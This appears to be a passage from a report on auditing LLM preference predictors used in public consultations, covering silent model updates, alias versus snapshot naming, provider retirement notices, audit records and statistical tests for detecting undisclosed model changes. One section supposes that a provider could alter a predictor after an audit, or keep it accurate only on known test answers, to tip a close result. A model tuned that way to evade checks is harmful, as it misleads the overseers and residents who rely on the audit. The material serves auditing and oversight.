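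There is some reason to expect a model to make the same error across a whole group. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey as people with given demographic characteristics. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the models' answers. The models exaggerated gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and in at least half of the cases their answers identified the wrong group to target. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

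Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not study updates, and a predictor given a person's own words needs group labels less. But to the extent it still relies on them, an update that changes what the model associates with a label will shift the predictions for the whole group together.

### Refusals and neutral answers

An update that makes a model more reluctant to discuss a sensitive topic removes some predictions rather than changing them, so its effect depends on how the organisers' software handles missing predictions. Suppose that, in the original example, the model declines to predict the approval of ten of the 32 people in group B who support X. If the software counts a missing prediction as disapproval, X falls to 52 approvals and loses. If it leaves those ten people out, X has 52 approvals from 90 people, or 57.8%, and still loses narrowly to Y's 58%. Leaving people out would not have changed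 X's share if the model had declined for the same proportion of X's supporters and opponents.

A refusal can also be partial. If a new version assigns 40% of its probability to the opening words of a refusal, and the software calculates the average rating without rescaling the remaining 60% to total 100%, a predicted approval of 4.1 falls to about 2.5.

Neutral answers are harder to spot than invalid ones because the software still receives a valid number. In the Lithuanian data, people chose the midpoint in 21% of their answers, gpt-5.4-mini in 33% and GPT-6 Luna in 45%. If only ratings above the midpoint count as approval, a shift towards neutral answers lowers predicted approval most for statements with many mild supporters.

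### New errors behind a stable average

Accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual answers change, as with GPT-3.5 on the medical exam. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips on 3,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two small open-weight models from Meta, accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but 277 of the 951 right answers became wrong and about 260 wrong answers became right. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but 365 of 1,245 right answers became wrong.

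Smaller gains do not mean fewer new errors. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved performance only slightly.

Sheng and Lu recorded one answer per question from each model, so some flips may be chance changes on questions where a model was nearly split between answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions from the same benchmark ten times and counted only changes too large to be this kind of noise. Llama 3.1 was reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points. It did worse in physics but better in law, economics and psychology. For the Qwen models, performance in law got worse, although chance could explain the total number of deteriorations. If the subjects were groups of participants, a rise in average accuracy would have hidden less accurate predictions for one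 group.

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (Lee and Wang, 2026) is closer to preference prediction. Lee and Wang gave three Llama releases real people's answers to one questionnaire and had them fill in another as those people. For 14 pairs of questionnaires, they checked whether the scores were related in the same direction as in the human data. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got 13 of the 14 directions right, but the newer Llama 3.3 got only 10. A broader measure, the correlation between simulated and human relationships, fell only from 0.70 for Llama 3.1 to 0.65 for Llama 3.3. Because there were so few pairs, Lee and Wang treat the ranking of the releases as only indicative.

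The rates from knowledge tests do not carry over to predicted approval, but the arithmetic does. Suppose that the update in the invented example wrongly turns six approvals of X in group B into disapprovals, as before, but also corrects six old mistakes about Y, three wrongly predicted approvals and three wrongly predicted disapprovals. Accuracy stays the same, but Y keeps its 58 approvals while X falls to 56, which reverses the result. The change in accuracy (corrections minus new errors) need not be related to the change in a statement's total (predictions that switch to approval minus those that switch to disapproval).

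### When the organisers select several statements

Methods that select a representative set can be more sensitive than a simple count because each choice affects the next. *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* (2022) grades voting rules by how many winners a single added approval can replace, from one winner to the whole set. Fish and colleagues' process generalises one such rule, Greedy Approval Voting. In an invented example that shows how far a change can spread, six people need a slate of three statements, so each statement represents two of them. For each of the six candidate statements, two people like it and the other four rate it 1.

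| Candidate | Supporters | Predicted rating from both |
|---|---|---|
| P | persons 1 and 2 | 5.8 |
| Q | persons 3 and 4 | 5.4 |
| R | persons 5 and 6 | 5.0 |
| S | persons 2 and 3 | 5.6 |
| T | persons 4 and 5 | 5.2 |
| U | persons 6 and 1 | 5.0 |

The process picks P and sets persons 1 and 2 aside. It then picks Q for persons 3 and 4, and R for the last two. If an update lowers person 1's predicted rating of P from 5.8 to 5.5, S ranks first instead, so the process picks S and sets persons 2 and 3 aside. P and Q have then each lost a supporter, so the process picks T next, followed by U. The 0.3 change in one prediction changes the slate from P, Q and R to S, T and U.

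The participants lose much less than the new slate suggests. Person 1's rating of their assigned statement drops from 5.8 to 5.0, but the average across all participants falls only from 5.4 to 5.3. The wording of a slate can therefore change substantially even when people are represented about as well as before. The change in wording still matters if organisers will adopt the exact text as a rule.

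In other cases, a representative method is less sensitive than a count. Only four approvals separated X and Y. A statement on a slate needs only a large enough group of supporters, so if it needs 20 and has 35, it may keep its place after losing six. In PROSE, the required number depends on the statement's length. When Boehmer and colleagues ran it on the Bowling Green data, 41 people shared a budget of 164 words, or four words each, so a 40-word statement needed ten supporters at the approval level in question. Such a statement may stay on the slate if its support drops from 14 to 11, but it can't be chosen at that approval level if its support drops from ten to nine.

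Boehmer and colleagues also simulated their algorithm with random errors in the predictions. Representation suffered far less than their worst-case guarantee allows, and the general pattern held when they made the errors more adversarial. However, they prove that no algorithm can offer a better guarantee against errors in predicted approval than theirs.

Organisers can test how fragile their result is. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) studies the probability that a given number of random changes to the votes alters the winners. An organiser can estimate this probability by changing some predictions at random, repeating the selection and counting how often the slate changes. It also helps to shift the predictions for one group at a time, because random changes understate the danger of errors that a group shares.

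### Using a second model as a check

A second predictor can expose errors that the two do not share. But if both run on models from the same provider, a single change to the training methods, safety filters or serving systems could affect both. Suppose the change lowers both predictors' estimates of group B's approval of X by the same amount. Both then select Y, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Boehmer and colleagues judged their slates with a second predictor that ran on GPT-4o, as PROSE did, so it would not have protected them against a change to that model.

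A model from another provider is a better check because one company cannot change both, but it does not replace human answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found exaggerated group differences in both model families they tested, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. When two models' predictions differ, the difference alone does not show which model is wrong.

### When the provider has an interest in the outcome

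Some consultations concern rules for AI companies. Fish and colleagues mention that Meta and OpenAI have experimented with public input on such matters, including how far assistants like ChatGPT should adapt to each user. The earlier edition of their paper used OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict people's opinions on this question. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject and controlled the model, though nothing suggests that it influenced the predictions.

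A provider in this position could wait until its model had passed an audit and then alter it. As the example with groups A and B shows, the predictor would not have to become much less accurate, because a slight bias in its predictions for one group could reverse a close result. The provider might not need to target the consultation, since training the model to describe the company's policies more favourably could also raise the approval it predicts for them.

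The two papers on generative social choice and the studies of changing models by Facchini, Kaplan and others do not report a provider altering a predictor to sway a consultation. But they did not look for such a case, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exists.

Companies usually update models to cut costs, improve performance or block harmful answers, and these motives are enough to explain every confirmed change described so far. An auditor can rarely infer a motive from a model's output and does not need to. Whether a shift is deliberate or accidental, the remedy is to test the version in use against people's real answers, separately for each group, and to reject its predictions if they fail.

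A provider that knew the test answers could deliberately change a model's other predictions while keeping it accurate on the test. The held-out ratings should therefore stay unpublished. The abortion responses and Bowling Green votes are public, so they are unsuitable as the only test.

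## Fixing the version and recording what was audited

Before an audit begins, an organiser can prevent some changes by calling a snapshot instead of an alias. Pinning the version this way does not hold constant everything that affects a prediction, and it works only while the provider keeps the snapshot running, so the auditor also needs a record detailed enough to show later what the audit tested.

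### Telling a snapshot from an alias

Providers offer aliases so that software picks up new models automatically. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers' models, always points the name `~anthropic/claude-opus-latest` to Anthropic's newest Opus model, according to its help page *latest resolution*. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its own aliases to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release, and Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* recommended specific versions for production use. Facchini reports that Mistral warns alias users that changes can reach them without notice.

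The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. Neither `gpt-4o` nor `claude-sonnet-4-6` contains a date, but the first is an alias and Anthropic describes the second as a snapshot. `deepseek-v4-flash` has no date either, and DeepSeek has changed the model behind it twice. Even a specialist paper, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), is inconsistent on this point, giving `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias in one passage and describing that generation's names as fixed in another.

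An auditor should find the provider's statement that a model name refers to a fixed version and keep a dated copy, because providers can edit their documentation. In 2025, Anthropic promised in *Choosing a model* that snapshots with the same date were identical on all platforms and did not change. Anthropic's newer wording limits the promise to the weights.

### What can still change behind a snapshot

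A model's response depends on its weights and on the system that serves them. That system includes a router that determines where each request is processed, safety filters that can block a prompt or an answer, and sampling logic that turns the model's probabilities into text. It also supplies a default for every setting the user leaves out.

Anthropic says that changes to this system cause minor differences, and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. Outsiders can't check that explanation. If an infrastructure update caused the five-week shift that Facchini measured in claude-fable-5-1, its effect was not minor.

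The new safety filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of a change in serving. The Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. A consultation on abortion that had audited Fable 5 before the break and resumed afterwards would have used the same weights, but a stricter filter could have blocked some of its queries. Because Anthropic published the date of the change, an auditor with saved responses could have compared refusal rates before and after the break.

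OpenAI's API can return a system fingerprint, a code that partially signals such changes. According to OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the code represents the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. It also changes when the user alters a setting, so an auditor can compare it only between requests with the same settings. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide still online in June 2026, recommends using the fingerprint to track changes on OpenAI's side.

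Users have reported problems with the system fingerprint. In the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, one user received only empty values. In another, *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model*, a user saw the fingerprint change between identical calls sent in a loop. A new fingerprint is therefore a reason to test the predictor again, but it does not prove that the model has changed.

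Organisers can reduce the risk from default settings by setting every option themselves, as far as the provider allows. Facchini set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.7 for most models, but could not set it for Claude or switch off Gemini's reasoning. In such cases, the auditor can only note that the provider controlled the setting.

### Names that outlive their models

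The alias `deepseek-chat` shows how often a provider can replace a model while users' code keeps working. Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it in the nineteen months from May 2024. Two of these came a week apart, V3.1-Terminus on 22 September 2025 and V3.2-Exp on 29 September, according to DeepSeek's *Change Log*. Most auditors could not have written up an audit of the first before the second replaced it. In April 2026 the alias moved again, to V4-Flash with reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek said it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

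DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these changes, so an auditor who knew when each request was sent could work out which model had answered it. Without reading the change log, though, users would have had no reason to check whether the model had changed.

DeepSeek's newer names have also been reassigned to different models, although they appear to identify one version. The name `deepseek-v4-flash` led to three models in less than five months. On 31 July 2026, the company replaced the preview model behind it with one of the same size and architecture that had gone through a new round of post-training, the late stage of training that shapes how a model responds. It retired that second model on 10 September. DeepSeek (2026) announced that the old name would temporarily lead to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture.

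DeepSeek also nearly replaced the larger V4-Pro. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Update Adds Responses API Support* (2026) reported in August that `deepseek-v4-pro` stood for the version DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, DeepSeek announced on 9 September that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. The next day it set the switch for 04:00 UTC on 14 September, but on 11 September it dropped the plan after users asked for the model to stay. It promised separate notice of any later change, as 第一财经's *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026) reported, but did not say how long it would keep V4-Pro available.

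In November, DeepSeek's English release note still described the abandoned plan. An auditor who relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that every V4-Pro answer after 14 September came from a different model. A retirement notice is evidence of what the provider intended, so an auditor also needs to check whether the change took place.

Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026. By 8 October, eight weeks later, it was redirecting requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash, according to its changelog. A consultation that audited gemini-3.7-flash in September and ran its selection in mid-October would have used a model it had not audited, without changing its code.

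Facchini concludes that Google disclosed the switch only on its website, not in the model's responses. But Facchini requested gemini-3.8-flash by name in the October runs, so those runs do not show which name a redirected request returns. An auditor should still save the returned name, since doing so is easy and may reveal a redirect.

### How much notice providers give

A snapshot is useful to a consultation only if it stays available until the consultation ends. Facchini took five companies' stated minimum notice for retiring generally available models from documentation dated 29 October 2026 and compared it with what happened to the models in the study.

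| Provider or host | Stated minimum | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Google | none for stable versions | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement in the study |
| Together AI (hosts DeepSeek's models) | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

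In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with practice, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. Two cases are too few to say how often this happens, and the notice periods on OpenAI's own list vary. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, but only three for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1.

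On 1 October 2026, an organiser who trusted the six-month minimum notice period could have pinned GPT-4.1 for a consultation lasting until the end of March 2027. Two weeks later, OpenAI set the shutdown for 14 January 2027. A published earliest retirement date, such as Anthropic's date of 1 September 2027 for claude-fable-5-1, is a firmer basis for planning than a notice period that has not yet started.

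OpenAI emails its notices to customers who are actively using a model, so an auditor who finished testing in the summer may never receive an email about a shutdown announced in October. Software can check for a scheduled shutdown by requesting OpenAI's list of models and reading the optional `shutdown_date` field. This check would miss a redirect like Google's, where the old name still works, so someone also has to read the changelog.

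A model sometimes remains available from another company after its maker retires it from its own API. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, although Anthropic had retired it from its own API on 20 April. Cohere's command-r-03-2024 stayed on Bedrock for eleven months after Cohere retired it. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown.

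These options can give an auditor time to repeat an old test, but the host may serve the model differently. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts can also store the same weights at different numerical precisions, which can affect the output. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model.

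### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard rates nine model providers on 29 questions about how they document changes to deployed models. Six of its findings are directly relevant to an audit.

| What outsiders can find | Providers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Versioned identifiers in the API | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Documentation of snapshots that users can pin | 5 |
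| A list showing which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

The gap between the first and third rows is the most likely to mislead an organiser. Every provider uses names that look like versions, but four of the nine do not document a version that users can pin. Changelogs only partly help, because most cover new models and prices better than changes to existing models. Only three or four providers (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of particular versions.

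GPT-5 illustrates the last two rows. OpenAI's report on its safety tests refers to the models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while API users call `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not specify which dated snapshot produced its figures. Anthropic does name the snapshot it evaluated, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the same system answers their requests.

The auditor of a consultation runs a separate test and does not depend on the provider's safety figures, but still can't confirm from the model name alone that the live run used the model that was tested. The provider supplies that name, so a match between the audit and the live run shows only that the provider reported the same version both times. The hosting company Replicate goes further by identifying each deployment with a code computed from its contents.

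One person scored all nine providers, and a co-author then checked the scores against the evidence but did not re-score the providers. Abraham and Bucknall also searched for counterexamples wherever every provider had scored zero, so the zero in the last row is more reliable than one based only on the initial scoring. The scores measure what providers disclose, so a low score does not mean that a provider changes its models more often than others.

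### The audit record

Because the provider may later remove the model, the audit record has to contain everything needed to interpret the result without it.

| Field | What to save | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Requested identifier | The exact name in the code, and the company that served it | Mistaking an alias for a snapshot, or one host's version for another's |
| Returned model name | The name in every response | Missing a redirect or a moved alias that the provider reports |
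| Fingerprint | Its value in every response, even if empty | Overlooking a reported change in configuration |
| Date | Date and time of every call, in UTC | Being unable to match results to a changelog or a fault |
| Settings | Every value sent, and every option left to the provider | Mistaking a new default for a new model |
| Full prompt and its hash | The complete text of every prompt, and a short code computed from it | Blaming the model for an edited prompt |
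| Scoring rules | The code that turns a response into a rating | Mistaking a software change for a change in predictions |
| Raw outputs | Every response in full, with all log probabilities | Being unable to rescore answers or find the cause of an error |
| Held-out ratings | People's hidden answers, with the date of each | Being unable to test a later model on the same people |

Facchini's first audit lacks the returned model names, which makes it harder to confirm which models were audited. For three of the four models, Facchini could still compare the volume of text in the saved prompts with the providers' bills, and the figures agreed within a few per cent. This check was not possible for GPT-4.1, the model whose identity mattered most a year later.

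The record should include the time of each call, because providers can switch models partway through a day. If DeepSeek had gone ahead with its plan for V4-Pro, two calls on 14 September could have reached different models. Facchini audited DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 that day, but through Together AI, and DeepSeek's plan covered only its own API. A record with only the model's name and the date would not have shown whether the planned switch could have affected the audit.

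A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so an auditor can confirm in seconds that two sets of prompts are identical. Facchini used this check to rule out the prompt as the cause of the change in GPT-4.1. The record also needs the full text of the prompts, because differing hashes do not show what changed. For a preference predictor, the full text is the final prompt for each person, including that person's answers, not just the template.

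Raw outputs matter most when something goes wrong. In Facchini's study, 251 of 248,400 responses did not follow the required format. One model's failures clustered around certain kinds of founder and certain hours, so leaving them out would have biased the results. A fixed rule could recover every malformed response because the full text was available. With a preference predictor, an auditor who saves only a final score of 4.1 can't tell whether the model split its probability between two ratings or put some of it on a refusal. The scoring rules also have to cover such cases, for example by stating whether the software rescales the remaining probabilities.

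The held-out ratings need more protection than the other fields. A test like the one by Fish and colleagues, which hides one rating at a time and puts the rest in the prompt, sends every rating to the provider. A test that has to stay secret therefore needs some ratings that never appear in any prompt. On the day of the audit, the auditor can publish a hash of the ratings file, which doesn't reveal the ratings but lets others check later that nobody has altered the file. The file should contain a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess the ratings in a small file and test each guess against the hash.

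The organiser should store the whole record outside the provider's systems. OpenAI scheduled its services for storing reusable prompts and for running evaluations to close on 30 November 2026. An auditor who kept the prompts or the test only there would have to move them before that date.

### Contract terms worth seeking

The notice periods in the table come from documentation, which the providers can rewrite. According to Facchini, none of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes to it. Google can discontinue an API at any time without liability. Mistral promises "reasonable prior notice" in its terms before discontinuing a service, but doesn't specify a number of days. Anthropic's 60-day notice period does not appear in its commercial terms.

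These are standard terms, and a customer with enough bargaining power may be able to negotiate better ones. Together AI's terms, for instance, don't guarantee stability unless the customer has a separate order form. A negotiated contract should include the notice period and apply it to redirects as well as shutdowns, since a redirected request keeps working and the change could go unnoticed. It should also name a contact who receives the notice even if the organisers are not using the model at the time.

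A provider is unlikely to freeze its entire serving system for one consultation, so the organisers could more realistically ask it to keep the weights and numerical precision fixed until a stated date, and to send a dated message whenever the filters, routing or default settings change. They could also ask to keep using the old model for some weeks after its successor arrives, so that they can test both on the same people's answers. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but that does not entitle customers to use them. OpenAI lets customers end the contract if it materially reduces the service, but that is of little use to a consultation that has lost its audited model halfway through.

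The organisers also need permission to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere, which scored highest on their scorecard, explicitly prohibits it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports named benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

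That dispute was between direct competitors. A city that checks predictions against its residents' answers is not building a rival model, so the broader clauses probably do not apply to it, but an explicit ban on benchmarking could. Together AI's terms also contain such a ban, so the host may restrict benchmarking even if the model's maker does not. The organisers should get written permission that covers repeated tests, outside auditors and the publication of unfavourable results.

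## Detecting a change that was not announced

A saved model name and a changelog show only the changes that a provider reports. To find the others, an auditor must send the same prompts again and compare the answers with earlier ones. Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently, so a different answer is not enough to show that the model changed.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

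Some of the variation is deliberate. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature, turns them into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. At a temperature of 1, a token with probability 0.3 appears about 30% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the token with the highest score takes almost all the probability.

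Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0, which should produce the same answer every time. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini's outputs differed about a quarter of the time at this setting, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, differed less than a tenth of the time.

This remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. To save time, a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same prompt can then receive slightly different scores depending on which other requests arrive with it. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers varying server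 load the main reason hosted models are inconsistent.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes the token a model chooses. They ran a small open-weight model on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared 32,640 next-token choices. Running the texts alone a second time changed none of the choices, while batching changed 62. In all 62 cases, the scores of the top two tokens had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of all the choices.

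The amount of noise also depends on the set-up. It was eight times as large in bfloat16 as in float16 (both are 16-bit number formats). It disappeared entirely with texts of 512 tokens, but with 384 tokens it disappeared only at the largest batch size. An auditor therefore can't assume that the noise measured on a short test prompt will be the same on a long prompt about a participant.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. A predicted approval rating will therefore tend to be noisier when the model spreads probability across 3, 4 and 5 than when it puts nearly all of it on 4. To detect a change, an auditor has to collect several responses from each period and check whether the two sets differ more than two sets from an unchanged model would.

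### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap test for model changes that works on APIs that return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. The API returns log probabilities for the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them.
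2. Repeat the request the same number of times in each of the two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one response but appears in others, give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
5. Calculate the test statistic S, the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

If a₁ to aₙ are the averages for the n tokens in the first period and b₁ to bₙ those in the second, then

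S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

In an invented example with three tokens, the averages are −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.62, −1.45 and −2.90 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0, and their mean, S, is 0.09.

A permutation test shows whether 0.09 is unusually large for this model. The auditor pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of splits that give an S of at least 0.09. If four splits do, the p-value is 0.004, and ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation. The auditor doesn't have to assume how the noise is distributed, because the random splits show how much S varies when the period makes no difference.

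To test the method on known changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five open-weight models. They trained some copies further on 1 to 512 example conversations, and in others they deleted part of the weights or added random noise to them. They compared their method with two others. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the text of longer answers.

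| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The AUC is the probability that the test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is enormous. Log-probability tracking was clearly more sensitive to very small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and Model Equality Testing required half.

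The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and assume one response per prompt each hour. At that rate, collecting the responses for a test that compares ten with ten others takes 20 hours. An auditor who wants an answer on the day of a live run can send the requests faster for a few cents more.

This test needs log probabilities, and only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter (23%) returned them. An endpoint is one model as served by one company. A discriminative query like the one by Fish and colleagues also needs log probabilities, so organisers who can run that predictor can usually run this test.

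### Suspected changes on 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. Each hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a suspected change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The table shows six of the ten providers.

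| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Companies that host such models made up most of the sample, which explains part of the imbalance. But OpenAI and xAI, which served their own closed models, had only one suspected change in 9.7 combined years, compared with about eight expected at the overall rate. The stable endpoints included `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, one of the snapshots that Fish and colleagues may have used. The test did find a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service.

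Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, because there was no ground truth. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so there were at most 35 separate events. In another case, on Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

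Such a strict alarm rule probably makes false alarms rare, but it also hides moderate changes. S exceeds 1.0 only when the typical token becomes about 2.7 times more or less likely, so the rule would have missed most of the subtle alterations that the method detected in the laboratory. Comparing each day with the previous one also makes gradual drift hard to see. For OpenAI, the test found no large, sudden shift, but it could have missed a moderate change like the one Facchini measured in GPT-4.1. Even for large shifts, finding none in 6.9 years can't exclude a true rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

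An auditor of one consultation should always compare new responses with those saved on the day of the audit, so that many small shifts add up instead of going unnoticed. This is a better rule than is possible in a survey of 189 endpoints.

### Inputs for which two answers nearly tie

If an API returns only text, an auditor can still look for changes by using prompts that the model answers inconsistently. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call a prompt a border input if two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely in the answer. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), finds these prompts and checks whether the proportions of the different answers change.

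To find border inputs, the auditor sends the model very short prompts, three times each at the lowest possible temperature, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries produce both 75% of the time. The auditor then collects 50 responses to each of five border inputs as a reference. Each later check needs only three responses per input, and the test statistic measures how far the new split between tokens is from the reference split.

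The low temperature makes the test sensitive because it magnifies tiny differences between scores. Suppose two tokens both have a score of 10, and an update raises one of them to 10.01. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50:50 to 50.25:49.75, which would take more than 100,000 requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the token with the higher score appears more than 99.99% of the time, so a handful of requests is enough. If one token had been well ahead from the start, the update would have had no visible effect at the low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, for small changes, a tied prompt becomes ever more informative as the temperature approaches zero, while an untied one becomes useless.

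Exact ties between two tokens should almost never occur, but rounding creates them, and noise from batching keeps both tokens appearing. On altered copies of nine open-weight models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also at temperature 0, reached 0.61 for a similar price and 0.88 for $67 a year. When the only change was a single step of further training, B3IT's AUC was still 0.87. B3IT's $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour and log-probability tracking's $0.14 covers one, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

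The researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 78% with a longer search that included models that reason before answering. They chose cheap endpoints, so the share may differ for the most capable models. The number of border inputs for a model can also differ between hosts. In an earlier search, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had dozens on Anthropic's own API but none in almost 15,000 requests through Amazon Bedrock.

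In early 2026 Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI had announced one of them in its changelog. On 29 January it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. This confirms that the method can detect a real replacement in a live service. Changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 on two other hosts might be related to a similar redirect that Together AI had announced six days earlier. The paper names no announcement that would explain the other five.

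Some current models don't allow this test. Facchini could not set Claude's temperature, and without a low temperature the test loses most of its sensitivity. Two endpoints on Amazon Bedrock hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin also reports that many providers' models behave differently at a temperature of exactly 0 than at one just above it. This difference is unexplained, and an auditor should therefore use exactly the same value each time.

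### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) is older and costs more, but it works with any prompt and needs neither log probabilities nor a low temperature. It collects several complete answers to each prompt from two sources, which can be the same API at two different times, and compares the answers position by position. If nothing has changed, an answer from one set should resemble those in the other set about as much as it resembles those in its own.

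With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected changes such as lower numerical precision or a hidden watermark in a median of 77.4% of attempts. It did much worse on the altered copies made by Chauvin and colleagues, which is consistent with this result because many of those alterations were far smaller. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. Eleven gave detectably different answers, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

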